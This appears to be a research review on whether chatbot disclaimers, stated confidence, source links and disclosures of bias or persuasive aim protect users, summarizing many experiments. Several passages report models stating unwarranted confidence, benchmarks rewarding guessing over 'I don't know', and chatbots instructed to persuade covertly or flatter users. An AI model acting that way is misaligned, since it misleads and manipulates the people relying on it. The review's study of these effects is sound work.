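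Errors may well cluster. The review cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) as evidence that hallucinations are concentrated near the limits of what a model has learned, which ordinary users can't easily see. It also mentions a field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which suggests that even experts can struggle to recognize the tasks an AI will do badly. A developer with test results for different kinds of question can find out much more easily where errors are likely.

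A specific warning can lead users to miss errors it doesn't mention. A user who checks only the citations will miss the 8 errors elsewhere, and if one of those is a drug dose, checking the dose might have been more useful. She might also become less careful about everything the warning leaves out. No study in the review varied the type of content to test whether people check some kinds of answer more carefully than others, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

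People may also reject a warning that doesn't match their experience. Some participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues thought the example conversations were unrealistic. One wrote that the AI in them gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". Another suspected that the difference came from paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Unlike the vague standard notice, specific warnings can go out of date whenever a company releases a new model, and a user who spots one obsolete example has a good excuse to ignore the rest.

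### Do people stop noticing?

People who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it, which psychologists call habituation. Hospital staff and pilots have a similar problem with alarms that go off too often. Users seem especially likely to tune out a fixed notice because it appears whether or not the answer is wrong. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the notice appears next to a right answer four times out of five. If the chatbot improves to 98%, that rises to 49 times out of 50. Users therefore have more reason to stop reading the notice as the model improves, even though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

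Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own reminder, which people saw only a few times in about ten minutes. They suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new users or for a chatbot that people use only occasionally. To keep it effective for longer, a developer could vary the wording or show the disclaimer only when errors are particularly likely. Showing it selectively would make it closer to a signal of likely error than a general warning, but the developer would need to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

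None of the experiments described here followed the same people for weeks to see whether a warning lost its effect, and Zhou and colleagues showed their cards only once. It is reasonable to expect users to respond less to warnings they see repeatedly, and this is the main reason to doubt that a good result from a single session would last, but no study has measured this directly for chatbot warnings.

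The poor recall in some of the experiments isn't evidence of habituation either. Many participants in Henestrosa's first experiment couldn't say what they had just read about AI, but it took place a year before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have been tired of its notices. Some may have misunderstood the question. Others probably skimmed the text, as people do with most text they have to get through before reaching what they want.

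Habituation is also mainly a problem for the fixed notices, because by 2025 the models that Sharma and colleagues tested had mostly stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers.

Daily use also differs from an experiment because the company that posts the notice advertises the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing a tool as reliable can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is supposed to raise. The fictional ChatAI was not advertised. A notice that has little effect in an experiment may have even less effect in a heavily advertised app.

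### Can a warning make a chatbot seem more honest?

A warning could also backfire by making users believe a chatbot more. People who admit a weakness often seem more honest, and a chatbot that carries a warning about possible mistakes might too.

People who say that disclaimers can increase trust in AI often cite Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small exploratory study from August. In the study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts on finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. In their written answers, some participants described the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, and one said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

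These comments show that some people interpret a disclaimer this way, but not that this is common or that it outweighs the caution other people feel. The ratings don't help much, because people trusted the AI texts about as much as the finance texts and slightly less than the medical ones, and the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them.

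Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything at the top of a page that looks like a banner. On the AI texts, people rated the influence of the top banner at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, a negligible difference. But people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

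The last of the three experiments reported by Henestrosa provides somewhat better support for the idea that admitting limitations raises credibility. Among its 512 participants, those who had read about the limitations of language models rated the article's author as more credible than the other groups did (p = 0.010). Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that any detailed information about a technology, even if unfavorable, may act as a sign of credibility. They cite a 2003 experiment in which people who learned why a decision aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

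But the text about strengths also raised credibility, so the effect may have little to do with honesty. If people were rewarding candor, a text about both strengths and limitations should have done at least as well as one about limitations alone, but its ratings were slightly lower. In the second experiment, by contrast, people who believed an AI alone had written the article found the author less credible after reading about the technology's limitations than after reading a basic description. The difference disappeared when people believed a human had checked and revised the article.

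The results of Zhou and colleagues are also evidence against a general backfire effect. After reading the cards, people rated chatbots lower on competence, honesty and goodwill. However, the cards listing the chatbots' faults came from the researchers, so people had little reason to give the chatbots credit for candor. People might respond differently if the chatbot or its maker admitted the faults.

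## What happens when a chatbot says how sure it is?

Unlike a general warning, a chatbot's stated confidence can vary from one answer to the next. If it tends to be lower for wrong answers, users can tell which answers to check. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate and users respond to it sensibly.

### How researchers measure stated confidence

A chatbot is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

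expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 35 right (70%), and it states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 right (60%). Its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high in the first group and accurate in the second. Each group has half the answers, so the average error is 10 percentage points.

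A chatbot can have no calibration error and still be unhelpful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, such as "I'm 80% sure" after every answer. Its users could not tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

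The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. With 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, which means confident mistakes worsen the score sharply.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some needed precise arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random and honestly reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

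Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103 each, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, by far the worst result, although it was one of Google's newest models. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person can't represent people in general.

Some models were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the questions meant to be unknowable, the better models often reported 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that, which suggests that some wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

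Results also depend heavily on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a test in which models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had calibration errors of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. Gemini 3 was second-best at the task, but its calibration error was 0.27. GPT-5.2's confidence in its surest answers almost exactly matched their accuracy, whereas most of the models were far too confident in theirs.

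Even the best models have been badly calibrated on very hard questions. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces February 2026 results from Scale AI, a data company that runs the leaderboard for the test of that name. The three most accurate models had calibration errors of 46% to 50%, on a variant of the measure that gives extra weight to large gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 50%. It got 54% of the questions wrong, so its error would have been only slightly higher, at 54%, if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Mistakes in the answer key may make the models look somewhat worse than they are, since one investigation suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect.

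Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models in September 2026 on tasks closer to office work. The models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching invented financial documents. In the harder version, they had to find the relevant documents in a full folder. In the easier version, they had only the relevant documents, and GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 83% of its answers were right.

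Sánchez groups the answers by confidence, and from his groups the expected calibration errors work out as follows:

| Model | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fable 5's confidence was also more informative. With the full folder, 89% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right, but only one of the six it gave with less than 60% confidence was.

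Sánchez tested models from six companies. In the harder version, the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. However, his automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of how they were written. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about half, so the models are probably less overconfident than the original figures suggest. None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which have since come out.

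### Why a model might guess

In the technical paper behind OpenAI's explanation of hallucinations, Adam Kalai and three coauthors argue that the way developers grade models encourages overconfidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the problem starts when a model first learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests don't reward that answer.

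A typical test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing always gives a higher average score. Kalai and his coauthors examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

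They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. To set a different threshold *t*, the tester makes the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

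The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave far more wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. A model that always answered "I don't know" would score zero and beat them both. Neither model was told about a penalty, so these scores don't show how they would behave if there were one.

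Kalai and his coauthors show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from those tests. Developers can also ignore the incentive. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, often declines to answer, although most leaderboards give no credit for declining. Tests that penalize mistakes also need a threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and his coauthors concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but they think this is impractical for a general test.

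### "I'm not sure, but…"

The best-known experiment on how people respond to a model's expressions of uncertainty is *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Microsoft. It randomly assigned 404 people to four groups and asked them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, while the other three saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. One of these three groups saw the answers with no uncertainty added. In another, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and in the last, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

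| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were more accurate. Impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People's comments may explain the difference. Those who saw the first-person wording more often attributed the doubt to the AI, while those who saw the impersonal wording more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information.

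The gain in accuracy needs careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues used an AI that was right only half the time, and people did best without it, so anything that made them rely on it less was likely to help. The AI's doubt also didn't indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong, because the researchers chose at random which answers would express it. In the first-person group, people were right 75.7% of the time when the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hedges seem to have made people more careful with all the AI's answers, as a good general warning might.

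The experiment used random assignment, which Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations lacked. People in the first-person group reported using their own web searches for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, so hedging can cause people to check the answers.

First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system. They rated their desire to use it at 2.91 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no doubt, although their views of its ability and honesty barely changed. A company that adopts the more effective wording could therefore lose customers, which gives it a reason to prefer a vaguer hedge or none.

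### The cost of doubting a right answer

A hedge on a right answer can lead someone to reject it. Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the two groups that saw hedges gives a rough idea of how often this happens:

| Wording | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
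| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If a share *w* of the hedged answers is wrong, the net gain is 8.4*w* − 3.0(1 − *w*), which is positive only when *w* is above about 26%. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, so *w* has to be above about 43% for a net gain.

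On these figures, if a chatbot were right 95% of the time and hedged every answer in the first person, its users would end up with about 2.4 fewer right answers per 100. If it used the same hedge only on answers that had an even chance of being wrong, they would gain about 2.7 right answers for every 100 it hedged.

These break-even points are very rough, because they come from eight questions and count every mistake equally. If acting on a wrong dose is much worse than ignoring a right one, hedging is worthwhile at a lower error rate. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking right answers that they eventually accept.

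### The model's confidence and the reader's

A model can contain useful information about its own uncertainty that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They showed people the model's answer with its usual explanation, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

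The discrimination score is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' explanations therefore failed to convey most of the information about which answers to doubt.

People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This is partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have rated it too highly. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

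In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed this wording and also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the difference was not significant.

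Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They did this using only the cases from their results in which the wording happened to match, and didn't test a chatbot designed to work this way. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers didn't improve. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. Similarly, a patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure about a dose would still need to ask a pharmacist for the right one.

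### Explanations that argue both sides

Explanations are persuasive in other ways too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had studied the subjects at school but generally couldn't solve the problems, so they depended on whatever accompanied the answer. The share of answers they accepted can be worked out from the paper's results:

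| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

These figures are too weak to support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and the two-point rise could easily be chance because each figure rests on fewer than 100 judgments. The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better, since it increased acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by five.

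Adding arguments for and against the answer was the only change that clearly improved both figures. This is a promising alternative to a percentage because it gives the reader a specific reason for doubt. It needs a larger test, and a convincing model-written argument against a right answer could lead people to reject that answer.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

The largest study of such features is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which combines interviews, a survey and an experiment, all from 2025. Four of the six authors list Meta as an affiliation, and one of the four has since moved to OpenAI. Meta makes a chatbot and would have less work if confidence indicators didn't matter. However, the paper reports its statistics in detail and still recommends clearer confidence information and easier access to sources.

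In the interviews, researchers showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence in answers about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took 85% to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

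Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 85% will mislead a user who thinks it means "already checked". The interviews had only eight young participants, so we can't infer from them how common each interpretation is, but they show that a company that displays a percentage needs to explain what it means.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Four out of five had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Almost 95% said they sometimes checked answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. To check, people most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what others had written about the subject. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

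People still said they wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. This was important to 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 42% for role-play and games. Perhaps few people ask because it doesn't occur to them, or because they don't expect an honest reply.

The experiment randomly assigned 5,151 American AI users to see one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot also had one of these additions:

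- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence
- nothing extra

People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

Before people knew whether the answers were right, adding confidence or source information made little difference. Small confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did (d = 0.13 and 0.16), and ratings often did not differ from those for a plain answer. People were also not good at spotting errors, since they rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right ones 3.78.

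Among those who saw any statement of confidence, high confidence raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Whether the answer was right made the same difference, with wrong answers rated 3.62 and right ones 3.77. A small effect from a label can therefore matter a good deal when people have little else to judge by. If the two effects add up, labels that always matched the truth would double the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, and labels that were always mistaken would eliminate it.

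However, people didn't take low confidence literally. A confidence level of 30%, read as a probability, means the answer is probably wrong, but the average rating across all the low-confidence versions was still on the accurate side of the scale.

After people learned whether an answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, while the answer's correctness had a very large effect (d = 1.94). Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy matters most. It does, but we would also expect sensible people to ignore the indicator at that point, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a clue about it. In ordinary use people often never find out, so the ratings given before the truth was known are more relevant to them.

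Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence statement and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. They suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. That might protect a company from angry users, but a chatbot that systematically understates its confidence is also badly calibrated, and people would doubt more of its right answers.

The experiment measured participants' opinions of a screenshot. They couldn't click on a source and didn't have to act on the dose. It is good evidence that small labels don't greatly change people's impressions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much they would change what a patient does.

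### Marking the doubtful parts

One interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to highlight the parts of its answer that needed checking. This should help more than a single percentage, since an answer may contain nine true statements and one false one.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested ways of showing an AI's uncertainty in different levels of detail. They gave eight medical questions to 192 Americans with university degrees. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, half the AI's answers were wrong, and people could search the web or follow links. One group saw plain answers, and another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with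 its own score.

The shaded words were supposed to warn people but seem to have reassured them. People agreed with the AI in 73.0% of cases when words were shaded, compared with 67.4% for plain answers. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

One reason may be that the shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, not how likely the statement was to be true. A model can give similar probabilities to two words with the same meaning, or a high probability to a false date. When most of the text is unshaded, a reader may take the lack of shading as a sign that the text is correct.

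The diagrams didn't increase agreement, but they reduced checking. With the diagrams, people clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized "all key information". Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. Checking less apparently did little harm here, perhaps because the questions were so hard that searching often failed to help. It would do more harm on questions that a quick search could answer.

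It isn't clear how much of these differences came from the level of detail, because Villavicencio and colleagues also changed the measure of uncertainty and the design between versions. Their result for shaded words conflicts with that of Bo and colleagues, whose colored highlights tended to reduce people's use of both good and bad advice. Neither version helped people reject mainly the wrong answers, so developers shouldn't assume highlighting is an improvement without testing their own design.

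### Do sources work better?

A confidence percentage can prompt people to check an answer, but unlike a source, it gives them nothing to inspect. Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study saw sources as proof they could inspect, and some used confidence mainly to decide whether to look at the sources.

The most relevant experiment is a 2025 study of explanations and sources led by Sunnie Kim, who also led the study of first-person doubt. According to Palod and colleagues, it found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers but explanations increased it, the same pattern Blanchard and colleagues describe in their review. Warren and colleagues add that sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

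Readers may find an error by opening a source, but the mere presence of a source can make an answer look well researched. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the source icons were only part of a picture. Answers with these icons had the highest average accuracy rating, although the differences between the individual versions were not significant.

Every AI answer in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment came with links to sources. People said they had used the sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked on a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the titles, and one participant wrote that if the title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". Despite the links, when a wrong AI answer included no expression of doubt, people answered correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who answered the same questions without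 AI.

Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed didn't use sources because they were in a hurry. Others doubted that the chatbot had found the right page, or had previously followed links to pages that didn't exist. Interviewees preferred designs that showed the relevant passage beside the claim. Readers can compare a quotation from a real page with the answer in seconds, which makes both right and wrong answers easier to check.

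## Does telling users about a chatbot's bias or persuasive aim protect them?

Users can catch a misquotation by opening the source, but they can rarely catch a slant that way. Suppose someone asks about rent control and gets five accurate, well-sourced facts that all count against it. She could check every one and find nothing wrong, because the slant is in what the chatbot left out. To notice it, she would have to know the subject already or compare many answers, as developers do when they test for political bias. A warning about bias therefore has to change how much weight she gives to everything the chatbot tells her, not just prompt her to check individual claims.

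### Bias that people can see, and bias that they can't

Warnings about bias help somewhat when users can see that the biased answers are wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to play clinicians and sort images of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more numerous. The AI advising them was biased, so its mistakes were either all false alarms or all missed cases. People who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people who were told that it was right 80% of the time, and they were less likely to keep making those mistakes later, when they worked alone. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI, although the task was easy enough to do well by eye.

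In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot they had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then revised their budgets after discussing them with the chatbot. Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

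Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of people who used a biased chatbot recognized its bias, but found no sign that recognizing it reduced the chatbot's influence. That is discouraging for disclosure, though only about 100 people noticed the bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. They may also have noticed too late, whereas a warning before the conversation would put people on guard from the first answer.

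Knowing about AI may have helped slightly. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people ended up less favorable to conservative policies (p = 0.01), and two of the budget results were in the same direction but not statistically significant. However, people rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have been harder to persuade for other reasons. Fisher and colleagues also describe knowledge as a control variable, which on its own can show that knowledgeable Democrats shifted differently overall, but not that a biased chatbot had less effect on them. The researchers call these results hypothesis-generating, yet they suggest that AI education may be a more robust remedy than fixing the models, a conclusion their data can't support.

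### Saying that an AI wrote it

The simplest disclosure is a label saying that AI wrote the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the true effect probably lies within two points of zero. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. However, the word "expert" might have offset some of the label's effect, so a plain "AI-generated" label could have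 a slightly larger one.

Other studies have found that AI labels have a negative effect, but often on what people say about a message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

Labels on AI-generated images do reduce belief in the claims the images imply. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a picture of an event counts as evidence only if a camera took it, whereas an argument, such as one about student athletes, has the same premises whoever wrote it.

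### Saying what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether an AI label protects users from a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. They ran the test in the week before the labeling rule in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026.

The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each of them one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds and then rated the proposal again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, presented itself as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. It behaved the same way for everyone, because the server received no data on which disclosure each person had seen.

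One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. The last group saw the same badge on a card that also stated the chatbot's goal, the position it would argue for and its instructions, and disclosed that it had been told to hide its purpose.

| Disclosure | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) | Adjusted difference from no disclosure |
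|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | +0.06 (90% interval: −1.97 to 2.08) |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | −6.77 (95% interval: −9.19 to −4.36) |

The label made practically no difference, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. They already knew what it disclosed, since 98% of the group without a label also recognized that they had been talking to an AI. In that unlabeled group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

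Disclosing the aim halved the chatbot's influence. People who had read about the aim didn't leave the conversation sooner than those who saw no disclosure. They wrote slightly more messages and looked harder for flaws in the arguments. A simple search for phrases such as "I disagree" found at least one in the messages of 15.5% of them, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative and wanted somewhat tougher penalties for the campaign behind it (by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale). The AI label alone didn't lead people to want tougher penalties, so a campaign would have good reason to prefer it.

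The main weakness is that the card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal its purpose all at once. Learning of such orders would make many people suspicious, and an openly partisan chatbot would have none to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three disclosures. They also chose proposals on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and they made everyone stay for two rounds, whereas a real voter could close the window. Having just read that the chatbot would try to change their minds, some people may also have been reluctant to admit that it had.

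### Is naming the aim better than naming the source?

Another pair of experiments suggests that a general warning can help even when people don't see the chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that chatbots can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side. Across 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in political attitudes by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The absolute effects were small, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment, on housing policy, and just over 3 points in the second, on 15 other issues.

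In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the chatbot would argue for. This barely changed the reduction (3.5 points instead of 3.2), but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the effect of the general warning. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly in either experiment, so the warning seems to have made people more careful about persuasion without making them distrust chatbots.

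Warnings about bias don't always work, however. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to write their views on subjects such as the death penalty while a biased autocomplete tool suggested text. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who didn't use its suggestions. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference. Perhaps people who are writing down their own opinions don't feel that anyone is arguing with them, so they don't argue back.

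In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" lowered their trust in it and made it seem less objective, but left them about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologize or make amends.

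The warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, which was not. These effects are nearly the same size, so the warning's effects on people's opinion of the chatbot and on its influence over them may differ less than the significance results suggest. Even if both effects are real, they are too small to give users much protection.

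Naming the aim therefore works better than naming the source for political persuasion in conversation, where Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two directly, but this isn't a general rule. A disclosure seems to help when it tells people something they don't know that affects how they should weigh the message, such as the source of a fake photograph or the aim of a campaign's chatbot.

The finding also applies better to campaigns, which know which side their chatbots are meant to promote, than to developers. If a model has picked up a slant from its training data, its developer has no persuasive aim to disclose and can only report which way the model tends to lean.

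### Telling people which way a model leans

Very few studies have tested disclosure of a chatbot's bias or persuasive aim. In the closest one, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it, with instructions not to invent evidence.

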